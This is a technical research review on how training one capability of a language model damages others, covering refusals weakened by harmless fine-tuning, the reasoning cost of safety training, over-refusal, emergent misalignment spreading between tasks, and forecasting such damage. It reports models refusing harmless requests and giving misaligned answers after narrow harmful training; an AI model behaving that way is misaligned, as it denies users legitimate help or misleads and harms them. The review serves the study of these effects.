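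Some of the rejected explanations could still be partly right. The gap shrank by about 40% when the false training used only audio, so direct overwriting may account for part of the gap. The results also depend on the measure. When measured by the probability of the correct answer, the gap disappeared after emotion training, and converting text to speech gave small but significant protection.

The main experiment compares the effects of one intervention on two bystanders, so it doesn't test whether training A harms B more than training B harms A. The results from training on one route at a time do allow that comparison. False audio training lowered the text score by about 0.26, while false text training lowered the audio score by about 0.22. Text training also had a stronger effect on its own route, about 0.30 compared with 0.23, so adjusting for the strength of each intervention would widen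 the difference. But the text route may be more fragile in general, since it lost more than the audio route in both cases. Two routes are too few to distinguish general fragility from an asymmetry specific to this pair.

### Task similarity and order in theory

Mathematical work on continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another, suggests that similarity alone doesn't set the direction of damage. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, derived exact results for linear regression. Suppose the model has $p$ weights, each task has $n$ examples, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the correct weights for the two tasks. If $p$ is larger than $n+1$ and the data contains no noise, the expected forgetting of task 1 after learning task 2 is

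$$F=\frac np\,\|w_2-w_1\|^2-r(1-r)\,\|w_1\|^2,\qquad r=1-\frac np .$$

The distance between the tasks is the same in either order. Only the last term changes, because it depends on the size of the weights for the task the model learns first. For example, let $n/p=0.5$, $\|w_1\|^2=1$ and $\|w_2\|^2=4$, with the two sets of weights at right angles. Learning task 2 after task 1 raises the error on task 1 by 2.25, while the reverse order raises the error on task 2 by 1.5.

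Task 2's error rises less than task 1's because it starts higher. With so few examples, the model starts with an error of 2 on task 2 and 0.5 on task 1. Task 2 still ends with the higher error, at 3.5 compared with 2.75, so it isn't better protected in any useful sense. A single ranking of tasks by size would predict the direction of the asymmetry for every pair. With more examples than weights, forgetting equals $\|w_2-w_1\|^2$ in both directions.

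This theory can't produce the kind of asymmetry in the example with two weights, because Lin and colleagues assume that the inputs for every task have the same distribution. That gives every task the same curvature in every direction, so one skill can't depend on a weight that another skill ignores.

Studies disagree even about how similarity affects the amount of forgetting. In the two-task formula, more similar tasks always interfere less. With four tasks, Lin and colleagues found that making the first two more similar could increase forgetting, both in theory and in a network trained on handwritten digits. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) reviews some studies in which forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity and others in which it grew as tasks became more aligned. Its own analysis covers a wider class of loss functions but gives only upper limits on forgetting.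 The task order with the lowest limit places similar tasks far apart when each task has enough data, and close together when it doesn't.

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, studied linear models in which tasks can use different parts of the input. They recommend starting with the least typical task and ending with the most typical. They also recommend training dissimilar tasks one after another. When five tasks formed a chain, each most similar to its neighbours, the worst order produced about seven times as much error as the best. When the tasks formed a tree, the best orders began with the specific tasks at the ends of the branches and finished with the general ones near the root. Both rules also improved average accuracy when small networks learned to classify images.

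The order of tasks can matter a lot even when no pair of tasks is asymmetric. Li and Hiratani derived a formula that gives the same total error in either order for two tasks of equal scale. Order matters in longer sequences because later tasks overwrite earlier ones, so it helps to finish with a task that has much in common with the rest. For the image tasks, Li and Hiratani estimated similarity by training a network on one task and testing it on another. They note that the result generally differs between the two directions, but they averaged the two into a single similarity score, so their ordering rules don't use the asymmetry.

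## Do safety training and other training damage each other equally?

Training a model on harmless data often weakens its refusals, and safety training often weakens its reasoning. It isn't clear which effect is stronger, because most studies measure only one, and the study that measures both doesn't use equal amounts of the two kinds of training. Both effects depend heavily on the form of the training data as well as its subject.

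### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a safety-trained model could weaken its refusals even when the data contained nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code. Qi's group suggested that the model might forget which requests are harmful, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with its tendency to refuse.

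In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the first explanation. They fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless datasets, producing 138 models, and measured the share of 288 harmful requests that each one helped with. This share rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 models.

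The effect on refusals depended heavily on the type of training data. Across seven of the models, fine-tuning with LoRA on general instructions or coding requests weakened refusals in 54 of 63 runs. Fine-tuning on mathematics or medical exam questions did so in only 3 of 42 runs, all with OLMo-2-13B on mathematics. Results also varied by up to 26 points between runs that differed only in their random seed, so a single run is weak evidence.

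The models' internal signals still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these signals in each original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifiers separated the two kinds as well as before in all 138 models. But just before the answer began, the separation had fallen to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals and 87% in the others.

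Harmless training therefore had little effect on the recognition of harm but a large effect on refusal, so the size of the damage depends on whether safety means recognizing harm or refusing requests. Recognition did weaken somewhat on requests from other sources, where models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original separation. The classifiers show only that the information was present, not that the models used it.

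The measured damage also depends on the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four chat models and tested them on 1,840 harmful or unsafe prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, an automated judge, marked as harmful. The results are for the version of each model that was most accurate on its new task.

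| Fine-tuned on | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Fine-tuning made Qwen3-4B safer on three of the four datasets. The large increases in answers marked unsafe after multiple-choice training are misleading. The Qwen models had learned to answer with a single letter and often did so even for harmful requests, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The choice of prompts could also reverse the result. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one set of prompts and more on another.

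### The cost of safety training to reasoning

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite effect in three reasoning models, all built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They fine-tuned each one on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, whose responses give a short, fixed passage of reasoning and then refuse, and SafeChain, whose responses contain long reasoning. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, one of the three models.

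| Model | AIME24, % correct | GPQA, % correct | MATH500, % correct | Average, % correct | Harmful answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

AIME24 and MATH500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests advanced science. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the average reasoning score by 30.9 points, to below that of the original chat model. SafeChain lowered the average by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original chat model. Part of SafeChain's drop is uncertain, since AIME24 has only 30 questions and the 10-point drop there is a difference of three questions.

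DirectRefusal may have taught the model to stop reasoning early, which would lower its scores on hard problems without erasing the underlying skill. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, so length alone doesn't determine how much safety training hurts reasoning.

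Safety training sometimes reduced reasoning ability without making the model safer. In another model, LIMO32B, training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8.1 points, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it lowered the GPQA score by only 1.0 point and harmful answers by 8.6 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the GPQA loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data. SafeChain's developers had reported that it could improve reasoning on some tests, which conflicts with the losses here.

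Other research supports the view that safety training can weaken other abilities, but suggests that developers can reduce the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on human preferences reduced translation, reading comprehension and question-answering ability. Averaging the weights of models from before and after this training helped most, though a small loss remained. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards to improve safety without lowering reasoning scores. Another approach keeps the weights that matter most for reasoning fixed during safety training.

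Protecting safety during other training can also reduce accuracy on the task being trained. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which restricts weight changes that conflict with a model's earlier safety training. With settings chosen for safety, SafeLoRA reduced harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B after mathematics training from 6.9% to 2.5%, but it also reduced mathematics accuracy from 68.5% to 49.7%. Settings chosen for accuracy gave 3.2% harmful answers and 67.8% accuracy, so most of the accuracy loss was avoidable. With Qwen3-4B, SafeLoRA improved both safety and accuracy.

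### Which direction is stronger?

*Safety Tax* comes closest to measuring both directions. The next table gives the changes in percentage points, using GPQA as the measure of reasoning.

| Model | GPQA gained from reasoning training | Harmful answers added | Harmful answers removed by DirectRefusal | GPQA lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 18.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.2 | 34.0 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
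| LIMO32B | 9.1 | 12.8 | 28.3 | 14.6 |

Reasoning training added 1.4 to 2.4 points of harmful answers for each point gained on GPQA. Safety training with DirectRefusal lowered GPQA by 0.3 to 0.5 points for each point of harmful answers removed. The larger ratio for reasoning training may not mean that it damages safety more than safety training damages reasoning, because a point on GPQA isn't equivalent to a point of harmful answers. An easier set of harmful prompts could change both ratios without any change in the models.

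Which kind of training appears to do more damage depends on how the loss is measured and which safety dataset is used. In proportional terms, reasoning training removed 52% of the original model's harmless answers to harmful prompts in s1.1-32B, and safety training on DirectRefusal removed 49% of the reasoning model's average score. Safety training on SafeChain removed only 11% of that score.

The two interventions also started from different models, reasoning training from the original chat model and safety training from one that had already undergone reasoning training. None of these studies compares the two at matched doses on separate copies of one model, so any claim that either safety or reasoning is more easily damaged is an inference from unmatched experiments.

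### Over-refusal

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Tests that contain only harmful requests can't detect this. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points out that a model that refuses everything would pass all of its safety tests. The 0.8% harmful-answer rate after DirectRefusal therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to refuse only harmful requests. The reasoning scores don't show this either, because they don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

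The refusal training by Lee, Han and Yun lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on ordinary questions far more than RMU did. It probably caused some over-refusal, but accuracy alone can't show how much of the loss came from refusals.

Justified refusal and over-refusal seem to share an internal signal. Cao and colleagues applied their classifiers to harmless requests written to look harmful. The classifiers for the original models flagged only 1% to 6% of these requests as harmful at the end of the request, but 47% to 83% just before the answer began. The later signal seems to track the model's tendency to refuse more closely than the actual harmfulness of the request. Ordinary fine-tuning that weakens this signal might therefore reduce both kinds of refusal, so a developer needs to test them separately.

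### Are refusals unusually fragile?

Refusals are easy to damage, but other behaviours can change even more. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven chat models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data mixed with general data, and measured changes in knowledge, default behaviour and the ability to follow instructions. The table shows some of the changes after supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, as percentages of each original score.

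| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of formatting | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |
| Coverage of relevant information | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Following instructions | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |

Not all of these changes are harmful, since some users prefer shorter answers. But the models also refused more often when part of the prompt was missing, and their willingness to attempt the task fell by 54.9% in Gemma and 17.5% in Llama. Ordinary training can therefore cause excessive refusals as well as weaken justified ones.

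Thede and colleagues also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Refusal of unsafe requests fell by 1.1% in Qwen and 7.1% in Llama. It was among the more affected behaviours, but not the most affected, since performance in other languages fell by about 9% in the worst cases.

Measures related to honesty changed less. Scores for avoiding unsupported claims and common misconceptions fell by no more than about 5% in any model family. Dymkiewicz and colleagues similarly found that training on other tests barely changed TruthfulQA scores on average. However, these tests measure accuracy more than honesty, and a model could do well on them and still mislead users in other situations.

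Specialised training can do much more damage to general behaviour. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models fine-tuned for mathematics, coding or nutrition with the original models. Scores for general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average. The nutrition models were trained to estimate the nutrients in a meal, but often did so even when the input wasn't about food. The share of such inputs they handled correctly fell from 98.8% to 22.6%. Recognising when not to give the usual kind of answer is similar to refusing, and this ability was just as easy to damage even though it had no connection to safety.

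The choice of scale can make refusals look especially fragile. In the study by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B originally helped with 0.7% of harmful requests, and one of its fine-tuned versions helped with 34.0%. Harmful compliance rose nearly fiftyfold, while the share of harmful requests that the model didn't help with fell by about a third. Thede and colleagues warn that when two models lose the same number of points, percentage changes make the one with the higher original score look more stable.

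A small internal change can also have a large effect on refusal, because the model usually either helps or doesn't. Even where the harmfulness signal before the answer had weakened, it still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly. As a control, Cao and colleagues tracked a signal for the length of the request. In models with weakened refusals, the length signal kept 58% of its original separation, compared with 38% for harmfulness. In the other models, the figures were 72% for length and 87% for harmfulness, so the harmfulness signal isn't always more fragile. The comparison is also partly circular, because the researchers grouped the models by how much their refusals had weakened.

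### Misconduct that spreads

Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers to one narrow kind of question can make it behave badly on many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied how this effect spreads across three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four types of task (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They found that it spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. In a small model trained on artificial data, misaligned answers rose by an average of 37 points on the trained task across all subjects, but by 5 points or less on most other tasks.

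Some of their experiments let us compare both directions. They first gave a "teacher" model harmful training on one combination of subject and task. They then trained a "student", a copy of the original model, to match the teacher's word probabilities on harmless prompts. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B students gave misaligned but coherent answers. A→B is the rate on B when the teacher's harmful training was on A. The last two columns divide this rate by the student's rate on the combination its teacher was trained on, as a rough correction for dose.

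| A and B | A→B, % | B→A, % | A→B, corrected | B→A, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring and medical advice | 74.8 | 44.2 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| Finance tutoring and medical advice | 56.8 | 28.0 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Finance tutoring and sports summaries | 42.0 | 10.5 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sports summaries and medical advice | 22.2 | 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Medical tutoring and sports summaries | 25.8 | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
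| Finance tutoring and medical tutoring | 53.0 | 45.2 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Most of these differences are large compared with sampling error, which is at most about 2.5 points for each rate, but each rate comes from a single student. The correction nearly removes the asymmetry between medical tutoring and sports summaries. It is imperfect because some prompts allow fewer harmful answers that still make sense, so a low rate on summaries may reflect the prompts as well as a weak dose.

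In all six pairs, misalignment spreads more from the higher-ranked combination to the lower-ranked one than the reverse, when the combinations are ranked in the order finance tutoring, medical tutoring, sports summaries and medical advice. The additive model of general effects accounts for 96% of the squared differences between directions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Harmful training on other combinations easily affects medical advice, but harmful training on medical advice spreads relatively little.

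Llama-3.1-8B gives a different result. Misalignment spread more from medical advice to finance critique (42.2%) than the reverse (31.3%), and more from finance critique to medical summaries (31.0%) than the reverse (6.5%). But it also spread more from medical summaries to medical advice (26.2%) than the reverse (18.0%). These differences form a loop, so no single ranking can explain them. They sum to 43.6 points around the loop, whereas general effects alone would give zero. Correcting for dose almost eliminates the difference between medical advice and finance critique, but the other two remain. This is evidence of pair-specific asymmetry, though it comes from only three combinations with one student for each.

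The format of the training data can also change how far misalignment spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), changing only the format, for example from advice to code, lowered the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. The harmful data for A and B therefore needs the same format, or the effect of a format difference could be mistaken for asymmetric interference.

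Good behaviour spread more evenly than bad behaviour in the experiments by Askin and colleagues. Training a misaligned model on good answers from almost any one combination of subject and task reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero across a broad set of prompts. Well-behaved teachers also lowered the average rate of misaligned answers in misaligned Llama students from 75.3% to 0.4%, while misaligned teachers passed on only part of their behaviour. Askin and colleagues suggest this difference may come from the models' extensive safety training before the experiment. Training on good answers may have restored behaviour that the models had never fully lost.

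## Can the damage be predicted before an intervention?

Developers can often predict which capabilities an intervention will damage most, and sometimes how badly. It is harder to predict whether changing one capability will damage another more than the reverse, and the main forecasting studies don't test this. Most forecasts also depend on earlier trial runs, so they usually require some training before the intervention.

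### Three kinds of forecast

A forecast estimates the effect on each bystander from what a developer knows before changing the model. It can rank the bystanders by damage, estimate the size of each loss, or predict whether A→B will be larger than B→A. Researchers judge rankings by rank correlation, and size estimates by the average error or by $R^2$, the share of the variation in damage that the forecast explains. The natural measure for direction is how often the forecast picks the stronger effect.

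A forecast can do well on the ranking and size of effects without containing any information about which direction has more damage. If an interference matrix correlates with its transpose at $r$, the average of each effect and its reverse accounts for $(1+r)/2$ of the variance. With $r=0.6$, a forecast that predicted the exact average for both directions of every pair would have an $R^2$ of 0.8.

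### Forecasts from the text alone

*PreUnlearn* predicts damage by comparing the forget set with text about the bystander. The researchers sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 sets from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions, adjusted to make the original words less likely.

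Damage fell with distance from the forget set. Gradient ascent raised Llama's perplexity to 5.20 times its original level on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 times on other topics. The average damage followed the same order for every model and method, but its size varied greatly. On the forget set, gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity to 12.85 times its original level, while NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity to between 1.05 and 1.65 times its original level.

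Besides measuring perplexity, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages to check for lost knowledge. After gradient ascent, Llama's accuracy fell by 9.3 points on questions about the forget set, 3.6 on others about the same topic and 2.9 on those about other topics. They did not repeat this test for the other model or methods.

The quantity they predict is the damage ratio,

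$$\rho=\frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)},$$

where PPL is perplexity, $e$ is the bystander and $f$ is the forget set. In terms of loss, $\rho$ is the rise for the bystander divided by the rise for the forget set. A value of 0 means no damage, and 1 means that the bystander suffered as much as the target. The average perplexities for Llama after gradient ascent correspond to about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

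The forecast uses 80 features of the two texts. Some features, such as passage length, vocabulary variety and the similarity between passages, describe one text. Others compare the forget set with the bystander. The researchers fitted three kinds of regression to these features, ridge regression, which is linear, and two based on decision trees. To test them on unfamiliar topics, they predicted each of nine topics after training on the other eight, and kept a tenth topic for a final test.

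Across all three regressions, the $R^2$ ranged from 0.34 to 0.87 in the rotating test and from 0.26 to 0.89 on the tenth topic. A developer has to choose one regression before knowing the outcome, so the next table shows how well the regression that did best in the rotating test predicted the tenth topic.

| Model | Unlearning method | $R^2$ in the rotating test | $R^2$ on the tenth topic |
|---|---|---|---|
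| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| | NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| | UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| | NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| | UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The forecasts for UNDIAL stayed mostly accurate on the new topic, but those for gradient ascent became much less accurate. NPO's effects were the hardest to predict overall. One possible reason is that NPO raised the loss on the forget set only slightly, and dividing by a small number makes $\rho$ noisy. This can't be the whole explanation, since UNDIAL's effects were in the same range and were the easiest to predict.

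Even the final test covers only one topic. The researchers also held out topics as forget sets, so some of the same bystanders may have appeared in the regressions' training data, paired with other forget sets. A regression could predict well partly by learning which bystanders are easily damaged in general.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for how well the method ranks bystanders. The main results give a rank correlation of 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across the two models. A control experiment on Llama gives only 0.541 for gradient ascent and 0.591 for UNDIAL, supposedly with the same features and test. The higher figures fit the $R^2$ values better, because an $R^2$ of 0.82 requires a linear correlation of at least 0.90. The lower ones could be averages of correlations within smaller groups, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

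It is also unclear how much a developer could gain by choosing a different forget set. The paper reports that damage varied by a factor of 2.15 across forget sets, but it gives the same figure for the gap between the forget set and other topics ($5.20/2.42$). One of the two uses may be a mistake.

Building the regression required 90 unlearning runs for each combination of model and method, but each forecast then takes almost no compute. The researchers did not test whether a regression built for one model works on another.

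### Can text features predict direction?

The most influential feature was the distance between the centres of the forget set and the bystander text, after a separate language model had embedded each passage. Like other similarity measures, this distance and the angle between the centres are symmetric, so predicting the direction of the asymmetry must use features of a single text, or ratios such as the bystander's average passage length divided by the forget set's.

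The linear regression makes this easy to see. Let $s_{ij}$ be the symmetric features of texts $i$ and $j$, $x_i$ the features of text $i$ alone, and $q_{ij}$ the ratios. The forecast for removing $i$ and testing $j$ is

$$\hat\rho(i\to j)=w_s\cdot s_{ij}+w_f\cdot x_i+w_e\cdot x_j+w_q\cdot q_{ij},$$

plus a constant. Subtracting the forecast for the reverse direction leaves

$$(w_f-w_e)\cdot(x_i-x_j)+w_q\cdot(q_{ij}-q_{ji}).$$

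The first term can only rank texts by how much damage they cause and suffer in general, so it adds up to zero around any loop of three texts. The ratio term also nearly adds up to zero when the texts have similar features. A linear forecast of this kind could therefore predict general asymmetry but would miss most pair-specific asymmetry. The tree-based regressions might do better because they can combine features in more complicated ways.

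*PreUnlearn* did not test whether the direction of the asymmetry can be predicted. It tested every unlearned model on text from all ten topics, so the predicted and measured values of $\rho(i\to j)-\rho(j\to i)$ could be compared without any new training. The averages already show that removing some topics causes more damage and that other topics are more vulnerable, which suggests that general effects are present.

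### Forecasts from trial runs

The transfer map estimates how each type of training question affects the others, and its predictions are based on measured effects rather than similarity. Siboni and Rostami used it to predict how accuracy would change if they replaced an equal mixture of seven question types with a mixture chosen for one target. They recorded the predictions before training the 54 models used to test them.

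The predictions for eight combinations of model, corpus and target were off by 2.31 percentage points on average. Predicting no change would have given an average error of 6.20 points, and predicting the same change for every case would have given at least 4.80, even with the best value chosen after seeing the results. The largest gain was 13.76 points. In two cases the map predicted a small gain but accuracy fell by about one point, though neither loss was distinguishable from zero.

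A second test used the map from Qwen3-32B to choose mixtures for four smaller Qwen3 models. The chosen mixture beat the equal mixture in 11 of 12 cases. The map's predictions were off by 2.28 points on average, compared with 4.64 for a forecast of no change. Maps fitted separately to the smaller models correlated with the Qwen3-32B map at 0.76 to 0.92.

The map fitted on cancer-immunotherapy abstracts correlated with the two neuroscience maps at only 0.28 to 0.55. This may be partly because the immunotherapy corpus was smaller, but a developer should still expect to measure a new map for each new subject.

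Fitting the map for fine-tuning takes a modest amount of compute. When Siboni and Rostami fitted it to 24 randomly chosen runs instead of the full set, the map kept 96% of the improvement on Qwen3-32B. Those 24 runs take about 22 GPU-hours, or 11 to 16 on the smaller models.

Choosing question types by similarity to the target worked less well. In four of the eight cases, it selected the most harmful question type, because a similarity score can't distinguish a similar type that helps from one that hurts.

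The map shows the direction of interference because the trial runs measure it both ways, so it doesn't predict an unmeasured direction. But its stability suggests that a developer could measure direction on a small model and expect much the same result on a larger one. The most asymmetric pair on Qwen3-32B, multi-hop questions and causal explanations, was also the most asymmetric on Mistral-24B and on the second corpus.

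Much shorter trials may also be informative. In *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) trained copies of a model on artificial tasks, such as combining rules or adding up a table, in four sessions of eight steps and 32 examples each. They used the resulting changes to predict how training on mathematics, code, science or reading questions would affect performance on all four subjects and on ordinary text.

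They built the forecast on three model families and tested it on two others, again recording the predictions before testing. The next table compares the forecast with one based only on the model's current scores. Error is in standardised units. Sign accuracy measures how well the forecast separates gains from losses, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Error from current scores | Error from short trials | Sign accuracy from current scores | Sign accuracy from short trials |
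|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1.339 | 0.624 | 0.366 | 0.754 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.172 | 0.554 | 0.654 | 0.657 |

Short trials roughly halved the error on both models, but on Granite they were no better at predicting whether a capability would improve or get worse. On GLM, the forecast had the wrong direction for every clear effect of science training. Liu and colleagues then changed how they combined the trials for science and code before testing Granite, so the errors in the two rows come from slightly different methods.

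The trials predicted the effects of training that was equally brief, so the results don't show that eight steps can predict the effects of hundreds. The sign scores also assess each effect separately, so they don't measure how well the forecasts identify the stronger of two opposite directions.

### Forecasts from gradients

Forecasting from gradients takes less computation, since calculating them requires no training. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine similarity between the gradients for an edited fact and a related fact. They edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT. The higher the similarity, the more the edit raised the probability of the correct new answer about the related fact, with a correlation of up to 0.85.

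Two statements can also have similar gradients when editing one causes a mistake in the other. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian in the models, they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the two statements were very similar even though their meanings were opposite.

Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and changes in facts that should have stayed the same. A developer could therefore use gradient similarity to predict whether an edit will change the facts it should, but not which other facts it will damage.

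Gradient similarity predicted forgetting even worse in a larger study of ordinary fine-tuning. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned OLMo models on 85 tasks, one at a time, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on about 140,000 pretraining documents. The dot product of the gradients for a task and a document had a correlation with forgetting of 0.06 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.01 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The correlation for text similarity was no more than 0.17.

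What a model forgot after one task was a much better guide to what it forgot after another. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.58 in the smaller model and 0.40 in the larger one. Jin and Ren therefore approximated the matrix of forgetting as a sum of a few simple patterns,

$$Z_{ij}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{r}\alpha_{k,i}\,\beta_{k,j},$$

where $Z_{ij}$ is the forgetting of document $j$ after training on task $i$. With one pattern, the same documents suffer most whatever the task, and tasks differ only in how much they do. That pattern alone explained more than half the variation in the OLMo models, and three explained at least 69%. In newer and more capable model families, the patterns tended to be more complicated.

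To forecast the effects of a new task, Jin and Ren measure forgetting on 30 documents after a trial run, then use a low-rank model to predict forgetting on the rest, much as a film service predicts a viewer's ratings from a few they have already given. The forecast's error was 22% lower than that of an additive model of general effects in MPT-7B, 4% lower in OLMo-7B and less than 1% lower in OLMo-1B. General fragility therefore accounts for much of what these forecasts can predict.

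The forecasts were accurate enough that replaying the documents the model was predicted to be most likely to forget reduced forgetting more than replaying random ones. The method needs either one extra fine-tuning run or measurements from the first tenth of the real one. It can't predict which direction of interference is stronger in a pair, because the matrix has tasks as rows and documents as columns, so it contains no reverse effects.

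### When do local measurements stop working?

Forecasts based on gradients or curvature assume that a model responds to a long training run much as it responds to small changes. Su and Zhang (2026) tested this assumption on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* They protected 64 facts in each run and tracked each fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most probable wrong one. A fact counts as forgotten when its margin falls below zero.

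Researchers pushed the weights slightly along eight directions and measured how the margins changed. These measurements predicted the effects of other small pushes, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five preregistered forecasts of actual forgetting failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times as large as any used to check the predictions.

Su and Zhang then tried to set an upper limit on the probability of forgetting instead of predicting the exact outcome. Their limit is

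$$U=\exp\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\left(V+c(a-R)/3\right)}\right),$$

where $a$ is the smallest margin in a reference run minus a small safety allowance. $R$ measures how much the fact's response to a push changes during the run, $V$ is the estimated variance from random training order, and $c$ limits the effect of one step. The formula applies only when $R$ is smaller than $a$. For example, with $a=1$, $R=0.4$, $V=0.04$ and $c=0.05$, the limit is about 2.7%. If $R$ rises to 0.6, it becomes 18%.

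A simpler version that ignored $R$ approved most facts but failed in 14 of 112 experimental conditions. On all 34 facts where it failed, $R$ was at least as large as $a$. The full version did not fail in any condition, and none of the facts it approved were forgotten in 34,256 tests, but it approved only 24% of eligible facts. Most of the facts it rejected also survived, so a rejection does not predict damage.

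This is the strongest guarantee among these methods, but it covers only short runs of 40 or 80 steps with plain gradient descent and LoRA. With Adam, responses stopped growing in proportion to the push after about ten steps. The measurements take as much compute as 38 ordinary runs for 40 steps and 68 for 80 steps. Running the real training 59 times without the model forgetting a fact would support the same 5% limit with 95% confidence, so direct testing takes less compute for the 80-step runs.

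Thresholds can fail outside the conditions used to set them. Su and Zhang designed a rule for deciding, in each condition, whether the simpler limit was safe. It worked in all the conditions they had used to design it but failed in 5 of 31 new ones.

### A check before removing hazardous biology

Suppose a developer plans to remove hazardous biology knowledge from an open-weight model with RMU. The following check combines methods from separate studies, and nobody has tested the whole procedure.

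| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose bystanders | Measured after removing hazardous biology |
| 2. Rank them by distance | Tested on Wikipedia topics; its use here is an inference |
| 3. Run trials in both directions | Trials can forecast fine-tuning; their use for unlearning is an inference |
| 4. Measure curvature | Tested in small image networks; its use for predicting direction is an inference |
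| 5. Test the final model | Direct measurement of the outcome |

The list of bystanders should include harmless questions very close to the target. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya wrote 100 such questions about biology for *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). After RMU removed hazardous biology from the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.7% to 57.6%, and accuracy on school and college biology fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. But accuracy on the closest harmless questions fell from 98% to 47%.

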